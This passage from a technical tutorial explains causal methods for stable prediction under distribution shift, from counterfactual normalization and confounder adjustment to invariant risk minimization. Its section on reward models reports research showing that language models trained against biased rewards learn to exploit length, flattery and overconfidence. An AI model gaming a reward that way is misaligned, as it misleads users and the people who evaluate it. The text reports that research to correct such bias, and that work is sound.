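Suppose, with invented figures, that systolic blood pressure follows the equation

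BP = 120 − 30T − 20B + u

where T is 1 for patients with meningitis, B is 1 for patients on beta blockers, and u covers everything particular to the patient. The developer estimates the two effects by regressing blood pressure on T and B in the training data. Each patient's untreated blood pressure is then BP + 20B. Fitting the equation requires knowing who had meningitis, but applying it does not, so the developer can make the same adjustment for new patients.

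Suppose two patients both have a blood pressure of 95, but only one is on beta blockers. Without the drug, that patient's blood pressure would be 115. If u is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and 5% of the people screened have meningitis, the estimated risk of meningitis is 0.3% for the patient on beta blockers and 51% for the other. An ordinary model given both blood pressure and beta blocker use would also adjust for the drug, but its estimates would also depend on how prescriptions were related to smoking at the training hospital.

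The adjustment can also make the classes easier to tell apart. If half the patients in each group take beta blockers, the drug doubles the variance of blood pressure within the group, and subtracting its effect removes the extra variance.

Graph surgery would give these two patients the same risks. Its formula multiplies P(T) by P(BP | T, B), and under this equation P(BP | T, B) depends on the two recorded values only through BP + 20B. Surgery doesn't require additive effects, so in this graph the counterfactual version needs a stronger assumption to get the same answer.

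### What the subtraction assumes

Additivity means that beta blockers lower blood pressure by the same amount whether or not the patient has meningitis. Suppose instead that they lower it by only 5 points in patients with meningitis and by 20 in everyone else. A typical treated patient with meningitis has a blood pressure of 85 and would have had 90 without treatment, which implies a risk of 83%. Adding back 20 points instead of 5 gives 105 and a risk of 5%. The developer can't choose the right correction for each patient, because it depends on the diagnosis that the model is supposed to make.

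Recent work on individual counterfactuals has the same limitation. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) estimates what would have happened under another action a′ by adding the predicted difference to the observed outcome y:

y + μ(a′) − μ(a)

Here μ is the model's prediction and a is the action taken. This applies the individual's residual, y − μ(a), to the new action. The error is the difference between the action's effect on this individual and its average effect on similar individuals. It is zero when the action does not interact with the individual's residual term.

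The causal graph also has to be correct. *CAFE* (2026) analyses a case in which a treatment A and an outcome Y both affect a third variable X, but A has no effect on Y, so the true counterfactual outcome is y. Because X is a collider, a linear model that predicts Y from X and A will still give A a nonzero coefficient β. Carrying over the residual then yields y + β(a′ − a), which is wrong however well the model fits. In *CAFE*'s experiments, carrying over the residual reduced errors, but it helped less in the four settings that violated the method's conditions.

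The parents whose effects the developer subtracts must be in the records, and the fitted equation must capture those effects correctly. Smoking can stay unrecorded in the meningitis example because it influences blood pressure only through meningitis and beta blockers. An unrecorded heart condition that leads to a prescription and also raises blood pressure would bias the estimated effect of the drug. If it made patients on beta blockers start 10 points higher than the others, the regression would estimate that the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points instead of 20, and every treated patient would look sicker than they were. Counterfactual normalization therefore works with hidden common causes of treatment and target, unlike the counterfactual Gaussian process, but not with hidden common causes of treatment and symptom.

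### Two simulated hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria first varied the effect of smoking on prescribing in a linear simulation. The normalized model had the same error in all 100 test environments, while the ordinary model's error grew roughly with the square of the change in that effect. The ordinary model could do better close to the training environment because it used prescriptions as evidence about smoking.

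A second simulation moved a model from one hospital to another. At the source hospital, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had a chronic condition, and at the target hospital these percentages were reversed. The timing of treatment also differed. The condition lowered blood pressure, and treatment changed it by an amount that faded exponentially with time. All the models were logistic regressions trained on 1,600 patients from the source hospital.

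| Inputs | AUC at source | AUC at target |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded blood pressure, treatment time, condition (ordinary model) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted blood pressure (normalized model) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| All of the above | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Surprisingly, the normalized model lost nothing at the source, even though the unstable inputs were informative there. This is probably because a logistic regression can use treatment time only linearly, while the adjusted blood pressure has the exponential curve built in. Adding the adjusted blood pressure to the ordinary model's inputs raised the source AUC from 0.95 to 0.97, although it is computed entirely from those inputs. Part of the normalized model's advantage therefore comes from a better description of the treatment. Comparing the last two rows is fairer because both models have the adjusted input. At the target hospital, the model that also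 uses the unstable inputs has an AUC 0.05 lower.

The researchers also tested the effect of poor counterfactual estimates by adding random noise to the true adjusted values, with a standard deviation that rose in steps from 0.05 to 1. For comparison, meningitis lowered blood pressure by 0.5 on the same scale. Leaving out the unstable inputs always reduced accuracy somewhat at the source. At the target, it helped when the noise was small but hurt when the noise was large, because the noise also obscured the information that blood pressure itself carries about meningitis.

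### Sepsis records with an artificial selection bias

The test on real data used the records of 27,633 patients at the researchers' institution. Of these, 388 had sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, in a form that disturbs the blood. The input to adjust was INR, a measure of the blood's tendency to clot. The researchers worked with a clinical expert to draw a graph in which INR depends on sepsis, age, seven chronic conditions and five kinds of treatment, such as anticoagulants and plasma transfusions.

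They set aside a third of the records as an unbiased test set. To create a shift in the rest, they randomly discarded 90% of the patients who had received a treatment but did not have sepsis. This multiplied the odds of sepsis among treated patients by ten, so treatment became a strong but misleading sign of sepsis. They trained on two thirds of the remaining records, tested on the other third and on the unbiased set, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

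Because sepsis is rare, AUC shows little of the difference between the models, and the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and the area averages precision over thresholds that catch anywhere from a few cases to all of them. Random guessing scores about the same as the sepsis rate, which was 2% in the biased data and 1.4% in the unbiased data.

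| Model | AUC, biased | AUC, unbiased | Precision-recall area, biased | Precision-recall area, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Normalized | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Normalized, with unstable inputs added | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The ordinary model lost almost half its precision-recall area and the normalized model about a fifth. Some loss was expected in both because sepsis was rarer in the unbiased data. The bottom row matches the top one, which suggests that its model ignored the adjusted INR when it could use treatment instead. The developer therefore has to remove unstable inputs as well as add stable ones.

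The study shows that the method works on real INR values when the researchers choose the shift and mark it in the graph. It is weaker evidence about natural shifts between hospitals, which usually involve several mechanisms at once. The adjustment also relied partly on expert judgement. Because there were so few sepsis cases, the researchers assumed in advance that each treatment would move INR up or down by about one unit on their normalized scale, then used the data to update these values.

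### Three levels of precision

Subbaswamy and colleagues place feature selection, graph surgery and counterfactual normalization in a hierarchy, according to how precisely each can remove unstable arrows from a graph. An extended version of the meningitis example shows the difference. Suppose that doctors also measure a blood marker that rises with meningitis, and that each laboratory applies its own correction for the patient's age before reporting it. The new arrows are:

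meningitis → marker, age → marker

Two arrows in the whole graph are unstable: smoking → beta blockers and age → marker.

| Level | Operation | Arrows it removes | Inputs that still inform the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditioning on chosen inputs | None, so the developer must drop every affected input | None |
| 2 | Intervening on beta blockers and the marker | Every arrow into either variable | Blood pressure |
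| 3 | Computing the marker without its age correction, and blood pressure without beta blockers | Only age → marker and beta blockers → blood pressure | Blood pressure and the marker |

Intervening on the marker removes its link to meningitis as well as its link to age, so a useful test is lost at the second level. The third level can keep the test because a counterfactual can set age to a reference value only in its effect on the marker, leaving everything else unchanged.

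The levels are nested, so any stable predictor from one level has an equivalent at the level above, but each step up requires stronger assumptions. Training data are always enough to learn a conditional distribution. The effect of an intervention must be identifiable from the graph, and a counterfactual also requires knowing the form of the equations. In return, higher levels guarantee lower worst-case error, according to the published version of the work.

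To remove the age correction at a new laboratory, the developer also has to know that laboratory's correction, because subtracting the training laboratory's version everywhere would leave the predictor unstable. Counterfactual normalization avoids this problem in the meningitis graph by cutting a stable arrow on the unstable path, beta blockers → blood pressure. The paper's own illustration of the third level is harder to put into practice because its unstable arrow runs from the target to an input. Computing the counterfactual would therefore require the value the model is meant to predict.

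### Adjustment without a full graph

Drawing the whole graph is unrealistic for models with hundreds of inputs. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, describes an adjustment that requires only a list of the confounders. It applies to "anticausal" tasks, in which the target causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The procedure is:

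1. In the training data, regress each input X on the target Y and the confounders C, which gives X = μ + β_Y Y + β_C C + residual.
2. Subtract the confounders' part from each input: X* = X − β_C C.
3. Train the model on X*.
4. For each new case, subtract β_C C with the same coefficients, then predict.

In the meningitis example, this is the same subtraction as before. Beta blockers count as a confounder under Chaibub Neto's definition because they affect blood pressure directly and are linked to meningitis through smoking. The developer also doesn't need to know how the inputs affect one another. If a confounder changes one symptom and that symptom changes another, the regression for the second symptom estimates the confounder's total effect, which is the amount to subtract. However, without a graph the developer can't see when an input can't be corrected, and the method assumes that the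 list of confounders is complete.

Step 4 is easy to neglect. Methods such as matching and reweighting remove the link between confounder and target from the training data only. The model then learns correct weights but applies them to inputs that still contain β_C C, so its errors change whenever the link between C and Y does. Chaibub Neto simulated this with a covariance of 0.8 between confounder and target in training, and covariances from 0.8 to −0.8 in the test sets. When the variance of the target was held constant, only the method that adjusted both training and test inputs had a stable error. When that variance also changed, the method's error changed too, though less than the errors of the other methods.

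### Why residualization removes too much

Neuroimaging researchers commonly use a simpler correction called residualization, in which they regress each input on the confounders alone and keep the residuals. Chaibub Neto's *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) shows that this also removes part of the signal. If the disease and the confounder tend to occur together and the regression leaves out the disease, the confounder's estimated effect includes some of the disease's effect.

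The blood pressure equation shows by how much. Suppose that half the patients in a dataset have meningitis, and that 80% of these and 20% of the others take beta blockers. Patients on beta blockers then have a blood pressure 20 points lower because of the drug and another 0.6 × 30 = 18 points lower because more of them have meningitis. Residualization subtracts all 38 points. The average gap between patients with and without meningitis shrinks from 30 points to 19.2, or 64% of its true size. In general, with one confounder and variables scaled to a variance of 1, the covariances with the target are

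causality-aware input: γ  residualized input: γ(1 − r²)

where γ is the target's direct effect on the input and r is the correlation between target and confounder (0.6 in the example). Chaibub Neto proves that the causality-aware covariance is at least as strong for any number of confounders, even when the true relations are not linear. He conjectures that linear models therefore predict better from causality-aware inputs, and proves it for squared error in some special cases. Because r differs between hospitals, so does the strength of a residualized input, and in his simulations its error varied widely between test sets.

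If the equation is wrong, some confounding can remain. A developer can check for this by testing whether the predictions are correlated with the confounder among cases with the same outcome, which they should not be. In simulations with non-linear relations, linear adjustment failed this check and more flexible additive models passed it. The additive models had higher squared error because they no longer gained accuracy from the confounder.

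The method also assumes that P(X | C, Y) is the same everywhere, which Chaibub Neto considers reasonable for diagnosis because the biology of symptoms seldom differs between populations. That argument is weaker for images, because a scanner that stores pictures with inverted colours changes the inputs even if the patients are the same.

### Features from deep networks

*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) adjusts the features in the network's last hidden layer instead of the pixels, whose relation to a disease or a confounder is so far from linear that subtracting a linear effect would achieve little. A standard classifier's output layer is essentially a logistic regression on these features, so an accurate network must have learned features with a roughly linear relation to the label. The developer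 adjusts each feature as before and fits a new logistic regression, without retraining the network. However, a linear relation to the label does not guarantee that the confounder's effect is additive, so the check on the predictions matters here too.

He tested the idea by training networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. In training, 98% of the low digits were green and 98% of the high ones red, and in the test sets this share ranged from 98% down to 10%. The unadjusted network got steadily worse as the share fell, while the adjusted one remained accurate. With little or no shift, the unadjusted network was better because colour was a useful clue. A third network was trained on data in which every combination of colour and digit group was equally common, and its accuracy was between the other two when the shift was large. The adjusted predictions also passed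 the check, with almost no linear relation to colour among images with the same label.

*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to detecting Parkinson's disease from real accelerometer recordings, using features from a network that had done well in an open competition. Age was the confounder. One test set had the same relation between age and disease as the training data, and the researchers reversed that relation in the other. Performance dropped considerably less with the causality-aware adjustment than with matching, weighting or adjustment of the training data alone. As in the sepsis study, the researchers created the shift themselves, and it affected only the variable they adjusted for.

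Other groups build the correction into the network. *Metadata Normalization* (2021) adds a layer that regresses recorded variables such as age out of the features during training. Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022) make the layer's coefficients trainable in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*. They report higher accuracy and less dependence on the confounders than with the original layer, on synthetic data and on brain scans from several sites. A model that is independent of known confounders may still be inaccurate at a new site, where unrecorded differences can matter more.

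Causality-aware adjustment subtracts the confounder's effect, so it needs the confounder's value for every new patient. Hospitals nearly always record age and sex, but they are less likely to record why a doctor ordered a scan or which settings the technician used.

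## Apply the same idea to text, images and language models

The methods so far need inputs that are variables in a causal graph, such as aspirin use or blood pressure, but a classifier receives a film review as a string of words and a scan as a grid of pixels. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a reviewer liked a film, and most of the horror reviews in its training data are negative. It will learn to treat signs of horror as signs of dislike and do badly on a website for horror fans. Genre is the unstable input, but the data has no genre column to mark or drop. Actors' names, plot summaries and words like "blood" all indicate genre, and some of these words also express opinions ("the acting was a horror"). The adjustment of deep features described in the previous section could help, but only if someone had recorded the genre of every review.

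### Reviews rewritten by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that their verdicts were reversed. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, a sports film's "worst" scene became its "wildest" and the rating went from 3 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes. The work produced 2,440 pairs of reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

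Each original review now has a revised version with the same genre and the opposite label. Even if 80% of the original horror reviews were negative, exactly half of the horror reviews in the combined data are negative, so genre no longer predicts the label. Simple models trained on only the original or only the revised reviews gave "horror" and "romantic" a lot of weight, but these words stopped being predictive in the combined data.

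The table shows accuracy (%) for a linear model that weighs individual words and for BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
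| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. Some of the improvement from adding revised reviews may come from learning the editors' style, since BERT could tell revised from original reviews 77.3% of the time. Tests on other kinds of text are therefore more informative. Kaushik and colleagues compared five models on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, with equal amounts of training data. Models trained on a combination of original and revised reviews did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

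Later results were mixed, especially for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust to difficult test cases. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that adding human-edited examples raised BERT's average accuracy on another inference dataset from 54.3% to 63.5%. But the baseline model was trained on only the unedited originals, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

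Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer the explanation that pairing removes the predictive value of everything the editors leave unchanged, including useful evidence. If they change only the adjectives in a review and leave in "I checked my watch twice", that remark will appear equally often with both labels, and the model will learn to ignore a good sign of boredom. Joshi and He also find that edits can make existing spurious correlations worse. For example, Kaushik and colleagues' workers often inserted "no" to create a contradiction, which probably taught models to rely on negation.

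If a lack of variety is the problem, looser edits should help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings the edited reviews improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a classifier to ignore genre. Let X(z) be the review as it would have been if the genre had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to genre if

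f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all genres z and z′

For example, replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant in a review should not change the predicted rating. Ordinary data never contain both versions of a review, so nobody can check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a condition that every invariant predictor must meet. Developers can test this condition if the data include genre labels, but the right condition depends on the causal relationships in the data.

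When the label is the reviewer's rating, the label causes the text. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that genre does not affect, and this part is linked to genre only through the rating:

genre-free text ← rating ← audience → genre

Here "audience" stands for any unrecorded common cause, such as romance fans giving higher ratings to all films. Conditioning on the rating blocks the path, so the predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

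Now suppose the label is whether readers vote the review helpful. The text causes the label, and the path becomes

genre-free text → votes ← audience → genre

The votes are a collider, so the path is closed until someone conditions on them. The predictions must therefore be independent of genre over all reviews, without holding the label fixed. (If genre and votes are linked only through the way reviews were selected for the dataset, the first condition can apply instead.)

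Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm. In an invented example, 70% of romance reviews and 30% of horror reviews are positive, and a classifier that ignores genre is right 90% of the time for both positive and negative reviews. It will label 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of romance reviews positive, but only 34% of horror reviews, so it fails the test for votes although it passes the test for ratings. A developer who forced it to label the same percentage of each genre positive would push it to use genre.

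Veitch and colleagues train a model with a penalty for differences between genres in the distribution of its predictions, either overall or within each label. They tested this on Amazon clothing reviews. In one test, they attached a meaningless marker to "the" and "a" and made the marker correlate with the review score. Flipping the marker changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the right penalty and at least 2.8% with the wrong one. In another test, the model was supposed to predict product category and ignore sentiment, but the wrong penalty made it more sensitive to sentiment than no penalty did. Models with the right penalty lost some accuracy on the training distribution but performed better when the unwanted correlation changed.

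Passing the test does not prove invariance, because the test compares groups of reviews and the definition applies to individual reviews. Changing horror to romance could flip the prediction for one positive review from right to wrong and for another from wrong to right, without changing the rates. The test can also miss dependence on genre if some genres are absent from the training data or if the graph omits a common cause of genre and text. Invariance can also be too strict. "Terrifying" is praise in a horror review, and a classifier that must ignore everything genre affects may lose such evidence even if it would be useful everywhere.

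### Invariant risk minimization

Both of these approaches require someone to name the attribute to ignore or the one to edit. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead uses data from several environments, such as review sites with different audiences. It extends invariant feature selection from choosing among recorded inputs to learning new features. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the problem as follows, where Φ turns a review into features, w is a classifier that uses them, and R_e is the average loss in environment e:

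minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

If the features include genre, a site for horror fans will need a different classifier from a general site, so no single w can be best at both. Φ therefore has to leave genre out. This is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version, given in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022), minimises

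Σ_e [ R_e(h) + α ‖∇_t R_e(t·h)‖² ], evaluated at t = 1

Here h is the whole model and t multiplies its output. The gradient is zero at a site if slightly scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss there. α sets the weight of the gradient penalty.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies the penalty but is not invariant. It matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training examples and an ordinary model on all other inputs. The penalty is computed only on training data, so it barely distinguishes this predictor from a truly invariant one. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor matches the ordinary model on most inputs and fails in the same way.

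IRM can also become stable by learning nothing. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results on images of digits whose colour is misleading. A model trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 0.36 in training and 1.44 in testing. One version of IRM had a loss of 0.69 in both, which is the log loss of a model that gives every image a 50% chance of belonging to each of the two classes.

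Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for handling unseen environments under the same conditions, because earlier studies had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Their DomainBed test suite had seven datasets, nine baseline methods and three rules for choosing settings such as α. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the state of the art on all the datasets. The choice of settings matters because the developer has no data from the unseen environment to show which α is best there.

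*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties like IRM's can increase training error so much that performance also suffers in new environments. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that fit the training data as well as possible. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) reformulates IRM and reports competitive results on several benchmarks, a weaker claim than consistently outperforming ordinary training, which remains the baseline. The 2020 comparison provides little evidence about today's large language models, where recent work has returned to counterfactual pairs.

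### Reward models that favour length and flattery

A reward model gives an answer A to a question Q a score R(Q, A). Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, modelling the probability that a person prefers A₁ to A₂ as σ(R(Q, A₁) − R(Q, A₂)), where σ turns the score difference into a probability. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. If people preferred longer answers because these contained more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Length then plays the same role as genre in the review example, but here the language model will also learn to exploit it by writing longer answers.

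Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Part of the cause was visible in the training data, where annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one.

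As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer to the altered one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

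Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original models had favoured flattery less often than people did. The method makes overcorrection likely because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the new pairs, so none of them includes a case where a list is the better format. The researchers also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human comparisons, but disagreement on lists and flattery still rose.

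Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid naming the unwanted features. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
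3. Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answer is now relevant.
4. It keeps the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on these together with the original data.

With Δ as the difference between two scores, the loss is

−Σ_preferences log σ(Δ) − λ Σ_ties ½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first term rewards a higher score for the better answer. The second term is smallest when Δ = 0, so differences in length or style should not affect the scores when neither answer is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

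The table shows RewardBench accuracy (%) for models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

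Most of the gain is in safety and reasoning. On Qwen2.5-7B, Crome's average lead over RRM was only 1.1 points, and it scored 3.1 points lower than RRM on hard chat. Crome's Gemma-2-9B model beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations that reword or reformat the inputs without changing their meaning. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the artificial answers, but Crome still averaged 85.15% on RewardBench when a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote them instead. This suggests that the benefit does not depend on one especially capable rewriter.

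Two papers automate more of the process. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to find which features a reward model is biased toward, then adds those features to rejected answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. *DynaCF* (2026) removes formatting, wordiness or tone from the chosen answer and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes.

An alternative to counterfactual pairs is to reweight the existing training pairs according to their measured effect on benchmark losses, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) do in *Patterning in Practice*. This raised a Gemma 2 9B model's accuracy by 14.2 points on the part of RM-Bench where style favors the wrong answer, while overall accuracy held steady. They traced a drop in accuracy on a safety subset to a small class of training pairs.

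### Errors in counterfactuals written by language models

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text often changes others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors when it rewrites an answer, whatever the instruction. They therefore have the model rewrite the answer to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and they compare the two rewrites. In an invented example, an unfriendly answer with typing errors scores 3, friendliness adds 2 points and correcting the errors adds 1. The friendly rewrite scores 6, so comparing it with the original suggests that friendliness adds 3. Rewriting it to be unfriendly again gives a score of 4, because the errors stay corrected. The difference between the two rewrites is 2, the true effect of friendliness.

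The correction assumes that the side effects are the same whether the model adds or removes the attribute, and that they add to the score independently of that attribute. If the model lengthens answers when it adds flattery and shortens them when it removes flattery, the two rewrites will still differ in length. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this double rewriting for their measurements.

Some rewrites do not change the intended attribute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether six models could make small changes to clinical questions that would change the correct answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, although MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded on 62% to 68%, depending on difficulty. The most common failure was a medically reasonable change that left the answer the same. Another 26% of the failures changed the case too much. Training on such examples would teach a model the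 wrong label or hide which change mattered.

Checking the rewrites with a second language model may not be enough. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes a model that inserted terms like "stock market" into a baseball story to turn it into business news. The story was still about a well-known pitcher, and human and machine judges can disagree about whether its category has changed. Crome's tie pairs avoid this problem by reusing existing answers with a new question, but Crome's better and worse versions still depend on the rewriter.

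### What happens when a language model is trained on the corrected reward

Even accurate counterfactuals would leave a problem specific to reward models. The language model learns to write whatever scores highly, so training shifts the distribution of answers that the reward model has to judge. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that correcting one bias can increase reliance on another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that penalized length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

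Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction of a biased reward from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward, or using it to pick the best of many answers from each model, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

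Srivastava and colleagues ran part of such a test. They had Gemma-2-9B write 32 answers to each RewardBench question and let each reward model choose one. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with the rest tied. These win rates are better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, but they can't rule out a bias that GPT-4 shares with the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges favoured flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people favoured them in about 50%.

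## Decide how much accuracy to give up for stability

Removing an unstable relation makes a model less accurate wherever that relation still holds. Graph surgery lost little accuracy in the aspirin example, but the loss can be much larger, and a developer who expects only minor changes may not want to accept it.

### The break-even point

Subbaswamy and colleagues work out the price for linear models with normally distributed variables, where environments differ only in the strength of the unstable arrows. They compare the stable predictor with an "oracle", the best model for each environment given all the inputs, and prove that:

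- the stable predictor has the same squared error in every environment;
- where the unstable arrows have zero strength, the oracle does no better than the best stable predictor;
- if the oracle uses a single unstable arrow, its error approaches zero as that arrow gets stronger.

A stable model therefore gives up the most accuracy where the unstable relation is strongest. An ordinary model matches the oracle in the training environment, but it keeps the same coefficients in every other environment. In a simulated example, the unstable arrow had a strength of 5 in training. The ordinary model had lower error than the stable one over a range of strengths around 5, but its error rose rapidly outside that range.

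Suppose a stable model predicts a health score with a squared error of 4 at every hospital. Adding a blood marker as an input cuts the error to 1 at the training hospital, but if another hospital's laboratory reads the marker d points higher or lower, the error there is 1 + d². The model with the marker has the lower error only when d is less than about 1.73. At d = 4, its error is 17.

If d varies between hospitals with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, that model's average error is 1 + s², which is lower than the stable model's whenever s is below 1.73. With s = 1, its average error is 2, half that of the stable model. But if d is normally distributed, it does worse than the stable model at about 8% of hospitals, and at one in a thousand its error is 11.8 or more.

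The mean error matters as well as the spread. Suppose all the other laboratories have a newer machine that reads 2 points higher. The model with the marker then has an error of 5 at each of them, even though the spread between them is zero.

### Putting unstable inputs back

A developer who can say how likely different shifts are does not have to choose between keeping all the unstable inputs and dropping them all. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a stepwise rule:

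1. Start with the inputs of a stable predictor.
2. Choose a probability distribution over possible environments and draw a large sample from it.
3. For each input left out so far, calculate the average squared error over the sampled environments if the model included it.
4. Add the input that lowers this average most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no remaining input lowers it.

They tested the rule on the same simulated example, using distributions centred on the training environment and sampling 1,000 environments from each. The ordinary model had a lower average error than the stable one when the standard deviation of the unstable arrow's strength was below 3.1, which covered about two thirds of the distributions, but its largest error was higher under every distribution. The stepwise rule uses only average error, so for standard deviations below 3.3 its largest error was as high as the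 ordinary model's. A developer who cares about bad environments could use the same procedure with a high percentile of the error instead of the average.

### Random forests on bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested whether the linear results also hold for a more flexible model, the random forest, which averages many decision trees. They used the bike-rental records again, but trained on one season (the source) and tested on the other three, with each season in turn as the source. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits of the source season. One forest used all four weather inputs, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which the search by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had picked out as stable.

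| Squared error | All inputs | Stable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Source season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, range from lowest to highest | 105 | 35 |

The forest with all the inputs was more accurate than the stable forest in the season it was trained on and, on average, in other seasons, but its errors in those other seasons varied three times as much. A company that loses a little money with each wrong forecast should prefer the forest with all the inputs. If one very bad season could ruin the company, the stable forest may be the better choice.

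The experiment favours the stable forest because the search for stable inputs used held-out data from all four seasons, which a developer would not have before deployment. The inputs may not have been stable either. The forest's error rose from about 41 in the source season to 58 in the other seasons, and the guessed graph behind the earlier eight-case comparison marks both humidity and wind speed as mutable.

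### Sixteen tasks where more inputs did better

The strongest empirical challenge to causal input selection comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They studied 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. Fourteen come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a collection in which every task has a shift attached. For each task, they consulted published research to sort the inputs:

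- Causal: the input almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
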